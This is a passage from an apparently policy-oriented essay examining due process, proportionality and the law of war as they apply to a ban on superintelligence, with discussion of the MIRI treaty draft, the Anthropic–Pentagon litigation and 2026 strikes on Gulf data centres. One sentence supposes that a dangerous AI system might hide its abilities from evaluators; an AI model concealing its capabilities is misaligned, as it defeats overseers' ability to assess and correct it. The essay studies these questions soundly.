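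An announced threat of sabotage seems to pass the publicity test easily because nothing is hidden, but Kant thought that an almost identical case failed it. He asked whether a state that feared a neighbour's growing power could attack first, although the neighbour had done it no wrong. If the state announced this principle, he thought, the neighbour would strike sooner, so the principle would defeat itself and must be unjust. His argument is close to the fear of a hair-trigger balance, in which each side is ready to strike first.

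Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the threat is conditional. Unlike a neighbour threatened for being large, a state can avoid sabotage by not starting an intelligence recursion, provided its rivals keep their word. That answer works only if the red line is clear enough for a cautious state to stay behind it. Their defence of ambiguous red lines therefore makes their position harder to justify morally, even if the ambiguity helps to deter.

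Kant also warned that a state's ability to declare a principle openly doesn't prove that the principle is just, since a state with overwhelming power has no need to conceal its plans. The United States, for example, could announce that it will wreck any foreign project it dislikes, and most countries could do nothing about it.

A government would probably announce the threat but keep its conditions secret. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends this arrangement for a different purpose, deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. It proposes a detailed, largely classified framework to guide officials and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. Congress could openly approve this arrangement, which would satisfy part of Thompson's condition. But if the red line itself were in the secret framework, citizens would have approved a threat without knowing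 what would trigger it.

The recommendation also conflicts with MAIM. It would have the United States threaten sanctions against any country that sabotaged an American AI project, while under MAIM every great power, including the United States, would leave its own projects open to sabotage. An American president who defended MAIM in public would have to tell voters that China may be entitled to sabotage a data centre in Texas.

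## What would due process require under a ban on superintelligence?

A ban on superintelligence would legally bind researchers and companies, and some of them would lose property, work or liberty. Officials would sometimes act against the wrong person or company, and due process exists largely to catch such mistakes.

### What a ban would do to researchers and companies

Under the MIRI draft, a company with more than 16 H100 chips could keep ownership of them. A large data centre would stay in place under supervision, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, which the Fifth Amendment permits only with just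 compensation.

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted. A division of the Coalition Technical Body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent. Member states may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and must stop people in their territory from doing so.

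Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think limits on chips would fail without them. By their figures, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100 chips would now need about two years to train a system using 10<sup>24</sup> operations. After five more years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally able system in about three days.

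Under Article IX, which deals with enforcement, each member would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who break the rules. The penalties must be proportionate, though according to the commentary they may have to be severe. A footnote suggests exploring whether deliberately pursuing superintelligence could be a crime against humanity. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it. Governments could also track where these people work, and the United States and China could place auditors inside risky organisations. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and around 70,000 people attend the top conferences.

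Most of these people would have done nothing wrong, since their research was legal when they did it. The draft lets a researcher's home government watch over an interview, but gives the researcher no lawyer and no right to refuse. American law would still let an American refuse to give answers that might incriminate her. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that this protection doesn't cover the fear of prosecution abroad, so it might not help her much with Chinese interviewers.

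The draft also gives individuals and companies no hearing and no appeal. Only governments can use its dispute procedure. The Technical Body could pause a training run, or a whole class of them, until it was satisfied they were safe, and either country's inspectors could refuse a run without giving reasons. Only whistleblowers get detailed personal safeguards, which are anonymity, asylum and protection from retaliation. Because of that anonymity, a scientist they accuse might never learn who accused her.

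Treaties often leave due process to national law, and Scher and colleagues expect member countries to add safeguards such as narrow powers and transparency. This is reasonable for countries with independent courts. In China, where the Communist Party controls the courts, a researcher would have little legal protection if the treaty did not require due process.

### A boundary that can move overnight

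A graduate student might start work in March on a cheaper way to train language models, after checking that the rules allow it. In April, the Director-General could use the draft's thirty-day emergency power to change which research is restricted, with immediate effect. This would make it harder to meet Fuller's requirements that rules be clear, stable and prospective.

The draft is weakest on clarity. It restricts methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and nobody has a measure for that. The student could ask the Technical Body whether her project was covered, and it would have to respond, but the draft sets no deadline. Making the boundary too clear is also dangerous, because readers can infer from a precise description of a forbidden method that it probably works. The US Department of Energy has this problem with nuclear weapons,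 and it keeps some of its classification guides secret.

The draft doesn't settle whether a member could punish the student for what she did in March. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and so does the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but has not ratified. Even a rule that applied only to future conduct would leave her with a problem, because although she can stop her experiments in April, she can't unlearn the result, and her paper may still be on a public website in May.

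American drug law shows that a government can ban something quickly and still be fair. In the 1980s chemists kept altering illegal drugs slightly so that the statutes wouldn't cover them, so Congress let the attorney general ban new substances temporarily. The government must publish a notice thirty days before a ban starts, and the ban lapses after two years unless the attorney general extends it by one more. In *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court upheld this power and interpreted the law as letting defendants challenge the ban at trial.

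Under the MIRI draft, an emergency order would expire by the time a thirty-day notice period ended. A government could avoid this problem by ordering the laboratories it knew about to stop immediately, and prosecuting only people who continued after they had received the order or after it had been public for some time.

In the United States, the Technical Body's decisions might not count as law. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also lets its members adjust the details after ratification. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat such later decisions as binding law in American courts. An American agency would therefore probably have to adopt each change to the research boundary. This would take some time, but the student would then have an American decision to challenge.

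### How much of a hearing is enough?

American courts usually answer this question with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how much a further safeguard would reduce it;
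- the government's interest, including the cost of the further safeguard.

Eldridge lost because the Court thought that written medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and because he could reply to them in writing, have a full hearing later and recover the missing payments if he won.

Due process generally requires a hearing before any final loss, but courts have long made an exception for emergencies. Under a 1977 statute, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public at a surface coal mine must order the work to stop at once. The mine's owner can then ask for temporary relief, and the government has five days to decide. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that this procedure satisfied due process.

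### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 courts applied these principles to an AI company, in a dispute that was not about a ban. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with it. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the measures while the case continued, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

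In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, on grounds that included due process, retaliation for the company's public criticism, and breaches of the procurement statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a thin government case, resting on a four-page memo that officials wrote after taking two of the three disputed measures. The officials' main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contradict this evidence. The company could easily have explained this beforehand if anyone had asked.

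Lin accepted that real urgency can excuse the lack of a prior hearing, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. Otherwise, she held, before labelling an organisation a security risk, a government must notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. A general appeal to national security doesn't remove these duties.

Hegseth had issued a parallel order under another statute, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The Pentagon had skipped procedures that the statute requires, but the majority called this harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the judges as finding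 that earlier process "would not have affected" the decision. The court also rejected the company's Fifth Amendment argument, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The same court had declined in April to suspend the order. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court that reasoned this way about a war would probably defer at least as much to a government citing a risk of extinction.

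The finding of harmless error is the bigger worry for anyone who relies on hearings to restrain a ban. The majority had a reason for it, since Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes, and a hearing adds little when the two sides agree on the main fact. But when officials accuse a laboratory of a forbidden training run, the two sides usually disagree about the main fact. If officials could excuse a missing hearing by saying that they would have decided the same way anyway, the right to a hearing would give laboratories little protection.

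The ruling may not stand. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the government urged the court not to rehear it (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### A laboratory stopped on secret evidence

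Suppose Congress has passed a law to carry out the MIRI draft, and a laboratory in Ohio has permission for a training run on 2,000 H100s, just below the limit. An informant tells an intelligence agency that the engineers have switched to a forbidden method. Officials want to stop the run tonight, but describing the evidence in any detail would reveal who the informant is.

The laboratory has a real but limited interest in avoiding a halt to training. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually resume a halted run from the last copy. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, ten idle days would cost a little under $1 million. Deleting the model or sending somebody to prison would cause a much greater loss.

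The risk of a mistake is high. The informant may have misunderstood the engineers' work or may hold a grudge, and the officials may be as confused about the technology as the Pentagon was about Claude. Further safeguards would help a great deal, because the engineers could clear up many errors within hours by showing their code and logs.

The government wants to stop the run and to protect its informant. If the extinction claim is right, its interest in stopping the run is enormous. A warning might give the laboratory time to copy the model to another site, just as a warning might help a terrorist group to move its money. But once the run has stopped, a hearing does almost nothing to endanger the public. The balance therefore favours a quick halt followed by a quick hearing, roughly like this:

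| Stage | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Before the halt | A senior official signs an order that names the run and the rule. A judge reads the secret evidence without the company present. The order pauses the run and preserves the model. |
| Within a day | The company receives the order and an unclassified summary of the reasons. |
| Within five days | The company replies in writing and at a hearing. A lawyer with a security clearance examines the secret evidence on its behalf. |
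| Only after the hearing | Officials may delete the model, confiscate chips or cancel the laboratory's permission. Punishment requires a criminal trial. |

If the officials can't find a judge in time, they could halt the run first and seek approval the next day.

The cleared lawyer is the weakest of these safeguards, since she can't ask her client about evidence she may not reveal. But the case need not depend on the informant, because inspectors can visit the building and compare the code on the machines with the code the laboratory declared. A person accused of financing terrorism often has no comparable way to prove his innocence.

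### The Kadi case

A laboratory outside the United States might get no help from American courts, because foreign companies don't always have due process rights there. The order against it might also come from an international body that no national court controls. The closest case began in October 2001, when a UN committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of supporting al-Qaida. The Security Council had required every state to freeze the assets of anyone on the list, and the European Union froze Kadi's. He denied the accusation, but nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a hearing.

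A lower EU court thought it had almost no power to review a measure required by the Security Council. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him. It accepted that the EU could not have warned him in advance, since he might have moved the money. But it held that the EU should have told him the reasons when it froze his money, or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could answer them and a court could examine them. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months to give the EU time to correct its procedure.

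The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons and listed him again that November. The courts struck down that listing too, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU needed evidence for at least one of its reasons. By then the UN had removed him from its own list, and his assets had been frozen for about eleven years.

The Security Council responded to this and similar cases in December 2009 by creating an independent ombudsperson, to whom people on the al-Qaida list can apply. The ombudsperson gathers information from governments, puts the case to the applicant and reports to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after sixty days unless every member of the committee votes to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the Council. The ombudsperson can't force a government to hand over secret evidence, and the process can take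 most of a year.

The treaty against superintelligence could have a similar office for researchers and companies, with much shorter deadlines. Those outside the United States and China would need it most. Either of those two governments can veto a decision of the Technical Body, so it could block a decision against a laboratory in its own country, but Brazil's government could not do the same for a Brazilian laboratory.

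### Can a government forbid an idea?

The ban on publishing prohibited research raises a further problem, since publishing is speech. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The Act made information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

The doctrine came before a court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the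 same information. The government dropped its case, the magazine published the article, and no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine was constitutional.

An advocate of a research ban would need Warren's reasoning, but it fit the facts of his case better. The weapon in his case already existed, and he thought the article might help another country build one sooner. A paper on a more efficient training method might bring superintelligence slightly closer without causing any identifiable harm. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart wanted proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". An advocate can answer that a hundred small advances add up to a large one. That may be true, but it would still be hard to prove that any single paper would cause such damage.

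Researchers can also argue that algorithms are protected speech. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that his code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, partly because officials had no firm deadlines and applicants had no proper access to a court. The ruling never became final, because the court agreed to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed in 2001 but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

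These cases suggest that a government could forbid a training run much more easily than a paper about one, with working code somewhere in between. If it tried to block a paper, it would probably have to go to court promptly and prove its case, as the Supreme Court has required of film censors since 1965.

### Powers already in force

Governments have so far taken much milder powers over AI companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

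Before the Commission fines a company, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. For other measures, the Act applies procedural rights from EU product safety law. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, officials may act first, but they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review their decision. This is close to the sequence for the laboratory in Ohio, although the powers concern models on the market and weren't designed to stop a training run.

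California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is milder still. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, and must sue to do so. A state department recommends updates to the law's definitions, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This process is slower than letting a Director-General move the boundary, and it gives companies more warning.

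### Is there time for a hearing?

Under the coal mine rule, officials can stop a training run immediately, and the company bears the cost of the delay while it waits for a hearing. This resolves much of the concern an advocate of a ban may have that a hearing takes days, while a run could become dangerous within hours.

A harder problem is that a judge might wrongly let the run resume. A legislature could reduce this risk by keeping the halt in force during any appeal. It could also require the laboratory to prove that its run was lawful once the government had produced credible evidence against it. Both rules would make it more likely that an innocent laboratory stayed closed, but such a laboratory could still win by opening its records. Hearings also make enforcement of the ban more accurate, which matters because officials who close the wrong laboratory may leave the dangerous one running.

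Opponents of a ban can object that a hearing held after a measure takes effect often comes too late to help, as Kadi waited years for his. Anthropic won temporary protection within a month because it could afford to sue immediately, but a small company might go bankrupt during a halt even if it was certain to win. A fair system would therefore need firm deadlines and compensation for mistakes, but the MIRI draft doesn't give laboratories either of these.

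Due process is also easier to provide when a ban produces fewer cases. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the bar for state intervention shouldn't be low, but that a ban adopted now need not be very invasive, because building an advanced system still takes huge numbers of specialised chips. They warn that a consumer laptop might be enough in ten years. Courts could give a few dozen companies a prompt hearing, but they could hardly do so for millions of laptop owners.

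## Can proportionality limit anything when the claimed loss is extinction?

A ban could do more harm than good even if every laboratory got a prompt and fair hearing. Due process helps officials find the right target, while proportionality tests whether a measure does enough good to justify its harm. Judges in Germany, Israel, South Africa and many other countries use the proportionality test to decide how far a government may restrict people's rights. Critics of drastic measures against AI fear that the test will fail to limit such measures, because almost any harm looks small next to the death of everyone.

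### The four steps

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, is one of the test's leading defenders. Barak (2012), in *The nature and function of proportionality*, divides it into four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the measure must have a proper purpose, such as public safety.
2. Suitability: it must be able to advance that purpose.
3. Necessity: no milder measure would advance the purpose equally well.
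4. Balancing: the benefit must be large enough to justify the harm to people's rights.

*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that some writers count only three steps because they treat the legitimate aim as part of suitability. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy is one of them, and his *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* gives examples of laws that failed. Germany once required applicants for a falconry licence to pass a shooting exam. The Constitutional Court struck this down as unsuitable because shooting skills don't make anyone a better falconer. Germany also banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses to stop shoppers mistaking them for chocolate. The ban failed on necessity because a label would have worked just as well.

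A measure can pass the first three steps and fail the last. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, describes a case about Israel's West Bank fence. The court accepted that one stretch served security and that no milder option would work as well. But that stretch would have cut villagers off from their farmland, and the court held that this was too much harm for the security gained.

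Measures against superintelligence should easily pass the first step, because even people who think extinction very unlikely can agree that preventing it is a proper aim for a government.

### A strike in numbers

Suppose a coalition is considering bombing a foreign data centre. This example uses invented figures and leaves aside whether the coalition may attack that country at all. Its analysts estimate that the strike would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 6%. With 8.2 billion people alive, they count this 4-point reduction as 328 million lives saved. They also see a 1% chance that the strike starts a war that kills 2 billion people, and count this as 20 million deaths. These are "expected" numbers, calculated by multiplying a number of lives by a probability, although the real outcome would be all or nothing.

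In expectation, the strike saves about 16 times as many lives as it takes, so it passes the balancing step. It would still pass if the chance of war were 16%.

The test can still rule out a measure. The strike breaks even only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point. An analyst who agreed with Yann LeCun that the whole risk is below 0.01% would calculate that the strike could save at most 820,000 lives in expectation, and would reject it.

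Counting future generations makes the expected benefit far larger. Assume that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion lives, and cutting the risk by 4 percentage points would save an expected 4 trillion. Even if the coalition were certain to cause a war that killed 2 billion people, the expected number of lives saved would be two thousand times the number lost. A strike that cut the risk by only one in a million would save an expected 100 million lives.

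The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a similar calculation in 2013. He assumed that the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. He was arguing that the world should give such risks priority, not defending bombing, but the calculation gives the same result for any measure that cuts the risk by that amount.

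Opponents of a ban can use this arithmetic too. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, and the strike helped to delay it by ten years, 300 million more people would die during the delay, which would offset most of the strike's benefit. If superintelligence would also help humanity survive for longer, trillions of lives would count against the strike as well, so the result of the balancing depends on who chooses the assumptions.

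Judges don't usually multiply lives by probabilities. In *Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy thinks legal argument can support only rough grades, such as light, moderate and serious, which he illustrates with the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Extinction would be serious on this scale, but so would the bombing of a city. That makes a stalemate of four against four, in which Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature. Rough grades therefore keep judges from weighing trillions of lives, but also give them little basis for ruling on the strike. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's account isn't representative of what the German court does.

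### Almost as good is not good enough

The necessity step would normally protect people from a government that resorted to bombing too early. However, as Barak explains in *Necessity* (2012), a milder alternative counts only if it would advance the purpose equally well.

Suppose that sanctions and inspections would cut the risk by 3.9 points and kill nobody. Most people would choose them over the strike. But the strike would cut the risk by another 0.1 point, which amounts to 8.2 million expected lives, so sanctions and inspections aren't equally effective and the strike passes the necessity step. In an ordinary case a judge could ignore such a small difference, but when the loss is extinction, even a very small difference in risk means a great many expected deaths.

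The balancing step can correct this if judges compare the strike with the sanctions rather than with doing nothing. Five of eleven Israeli judges reasoned this way about a law that barred Israelis' spouses who lived in the occupied territories from entering Israel. Barak writes that they thought the law disproportionate because a blanket ban added too little security, compared with the earlier individual checks, to justify the extra harm. By the same reasoning, the strike would save 8.2 million more expected lives than the sanctions but take 20 million, so it fails, although it passed easily when compared with doing nothing.

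This correction depends on counting only people alive now. If the sum includes 100 trillion future lives, 0.1 percentage point amounts to 100 billion lives, and the strike passes the proportionality test again.

The outcome also depends on which side has the burden of proof. South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995 partly because the state had not shown that life imprisonment would fail to achieve the same purposes. A court taking this approach to the strike would ask the government to show that sanctions would fall short. But nobody can measure a difference of 0.1 point in the chance of something that has never happened, so whichever side has to prove the difference will probably lose.

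### A strike that makes things worse

Alexy notes that laws rarely fail the suitability test, because most measures advance their aim at least a little. For measures against extinction, however, suitability may be the most useful of the four tests, because it depends on whether the measure lowers or raises the risk, not on how much is at stake.

Suppose the strike frightens two other governments into hiding their AI projects and working faster, so that the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 12%. The strike then adds 164 million expected deaths, not counting those in the war. Including future generations raises the expected loss to 2 trillion lives. High stakes can't justify a measure that increases the danger, because they also increase the expected harm it does.

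A strike may also only postpone the danger. If the owners replace their chips within a year and nothing else has changed, people are as likely to die as before, only later. Advocates can fairly reply that 8.2 billion people would each value another year, and that governments might use the time to agree on a treaty. A government that relies on the second argument should be able to say how it would use the year. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, even a joint American and Chinese halt would probably hold for only a couple of years, because the next country would catch up.

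The suitability step is weak because the attacker makes the forecast. If a court had asked beforehand only whether Israel's raid on Osirak could help, it would probably have allowed the raid, which may have backfired.

### Four repairs and their costs

A court could demand better evidence before it gives a risk estimate full weight. Alexy builds this into what he calls the weight formula:

W<sub>i,j</sub> = (I<sub>i</sub> × W<sub>i</sub> × R<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (I<sub>j</sub> × W<sub>j</sub> × R<sub>j</sub>)

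Here *i* is the right that a measure restricts and *j* is the right or goal that it serves. *I* is how serious the harm to each would be, *W* is how much each matters in general, and *R* is how reliable the factual claims are. If the result is above 1, the restricted right takes priority. Alexy suggests setting *R* at 1 for reliable claims, 1/2 for plausible ones and 1/4 for claims that are merely not evidently false.

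Human life is at stake on both sides of the strike case, so the two general weights cancel out. The deaths of people in the building are serious and nearly certain, which gives 4 × 1. Extinction is serious but at best plausible on present evidence, which gives 4 × 1/2. Dividing the first product by the second gives 2, so the strike fails.

The drawback of this repair is that good evidence may come too late. If a system that could kill everyone would also hide its abilities, as some researchers fear, the first reliable proof might be the catastrophe itself. The standard must also apply to both sides, because a court that discounted only one side's estimates would prejudge the case. The 1% chance of a world war is as much of a guess as the 4-point cut in risk.

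Another repair is to count only near-term effects that the evidence supports well. This removes the 100 trillion future people and brings the sum back to 328 million against 20 million, which rules out the most extravagant arguments but not the strike. Many people will object that governments ought to care about later generations, as they do when they decide where to bury nuclear waste. This repair would also exclude some of the best arguments against drastic measures, because the worst effects of such measures can be slow and hard to prove. For example, a successful strike might persuade other states, twenty years later, that they too may bomb any laboratory they fear.

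Some lawyers and philosophers would rule out certain acts without weighing them against their benefits. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they are likely to die anyway. Alexy comes close to an absolute rule, writing in *Balancing and Subsumption* that extraordinarily serious violations "can hardly ever be justified", however strong the reasons for them.

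An absolute limit is the only one of these repairs that no estimate can overturn, but it also risks the worst outcome. If the extinction claim is right and the forbidden act is the only way to prevent extinction, the few people protected by the limit die anyway, along with everyone else. The German judges may have had a similar worry, since they left open whether their answer would hold if an attack threatened to destroy the state. Philosophers who would lift the limit in a "supreme emergency" avoid this result, but extinction is the clearest such emergency, so their exception would apply whenever someone convincingly claimed that extinction was at stake.

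Narrow limits are easier to accept. A coalition could promise never to target engineers in their homes and never to use nuclear weapons first. Yudkowsky already accepts the limit on nuclear weapons, and neither promise would rule out a conventional attack on a building.

Finally, a panel of people with no stake in the decision could review the numbers. It could check whether the analysts had compared the strike with doing nothing when sanctions were available, forgotten that rivals might speed up, or counted future people in the benefits but not in the harms. It couldn't settle whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because the best-informed experts disagree.

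Review takes time, and it requires governments to show secret intelligence to outsiders. Suitable panel members would be hard to find, since many people who understand the technology have worked for AI companies or campaigned against them. A panel's approval could also make a guess look like a measurement. Still, checking the comparison and the direction of the effect seems the most promising repair, because people can agree to it without ignoring future generations or accepting extinction.

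### Is a 10% risk already too high?

Scher and colleagues, who advocate a ban, argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction would be inconsistent with how people manage other dangers. They write that governments impose strict safeguards, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. A 10% chance of extinction spread over a decade is about 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times that limit. Spread over a century, it would still be ten times the limit. The limit is for one person's risk of death, so this comparison doesn't account for everyone dying at once.

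Critics can answer that the two kinds of number aren't alike, because engineers calculate a reactor's risk from how often each pump and valve fails, while the 10% is the median answer in an opinion poll. Advocates can fairly reply that a nuclear operator has to show that its plant is safe, and wouldn't get a licence if it couldn't calculate the risk.

This is a strong argument for refusing to license a training run, but a much weaker one for bombing someone else's. A British inspector who finds a British reactor too dangerous can close it, but no safety rule allows her to attack a reactor in France. Standards for tolerable risk show that a danger is large enough to act on and that the developer should bear the burden of proof, but not how many people a government may kill to reduce that danger.

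### Proportionality in war

The law and ethics of war already contain versions of two of the repairs, because they restrict what may be weighed and put some targets off limits whatever the balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the moral evaluation of a war as a whole, traditionally called *jus ad bellum*, from the evaluation of individual acts within it, called *jus in bello*. Each has its own test of proportionality.

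The decision to go to war is proportionate if the good the war can be expected to do justifies the destruction, but only some goods count. The philosopher Thomas Hurka points out in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that traditional just war theory forbids some wars that would have the best overall outcome. It requires a just cause, which only a few kinds of good provide, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide. A government can't, for instance, defend an invasion by pointing to the jobs it will create in arms factories.

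Preventing an accidental extinction isn't on the traditional list of reasons for war, but it would be strange to accept preventing genocide as a reason and reject preventing the death of everyone. Counting the 100 trillion future people is more doubtful. Few people would think a war justified because it led to a larger population a thousand years later, and someone who excludes that benefit could exclude these future people as well.

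Once the fighting begins, proportionality applies to each attack. Commanders must not launch one if they expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The reason for the war doesn't change this test. As Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains, the same rules bind the aggressor and the victim. An officer planning the coalition's strike therefore couldn't count the survival of humanity as a military advantage, only the attack's effect on the enemy's ability to fight.

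### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Lawyers had to apply these rules to data centres in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. A strike in Bahrain damaged a third, apparently when a drone landed nearby. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

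*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists three Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem among the businesses that reported outages. Iranian state media called the data centers legitimate targets because the American military used AI systems hosted on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude.

On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as targets, urged their staff to leave their workplaces and set a deadline for the following evening. News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* reports that the Guard then hit AWS in Bahrain again. In September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of its three zones in the UAE, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes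 on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost their data permanently.

Under the law of war, a building is either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective. It is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it offers a definite military advantage. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon don't by themselves make its buildings military objectives, because the particular building must be serving the military or about to. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

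Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard had struck the centres "to identify the role" they played for the enemy. Just Security points out that an attacker has to identify that role before striking. There is no public evidence that any army was using these sites, and the United States normally requires its cloud providers to keep government data on American soil. If the sites had no military use and almost certainly weren't going to have one, the strikes were unlawful, however little harm they did.

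If an army was using the data centres, they probably served banks and shops as well. Lawyers disagree about such dual-use buildings. The United States and Israel hold that a building with a military use is a military objective as a whole, so the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count that damage and consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

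On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable injury and death among people who depend on the services. If a hospital lost critical systems, any resulting harm to patients would count. Losing access to a banking app for a few days doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Moffet and Travers add that data centres also run software for water supplies and desalination, which Gulf cities can't do without. But an attacker may not know what depends on a particular building. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers can't always tell.

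Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's attacks were "likely war crimes", while Just Security declines to give a final verdict. They differ mainly over how much to infer from the lack of public evidence. Iranian commanders may have had information that nobody else has seen, so Just Security's position is safer. But the commanders needed that information before they attacked, and the explanation on state television suggests they didn't have it.

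### What the same rules mean for a training run

These rules could prevent a coalition from bombing a data centre to stop a superintelligence. If a private company is training the system and no army uses it or plans to, the data centre is a civilian object. The coalition may not bomb it, even if doing so would save far more lives than it took, because proportionality is weighed only for attacks on military objectives.

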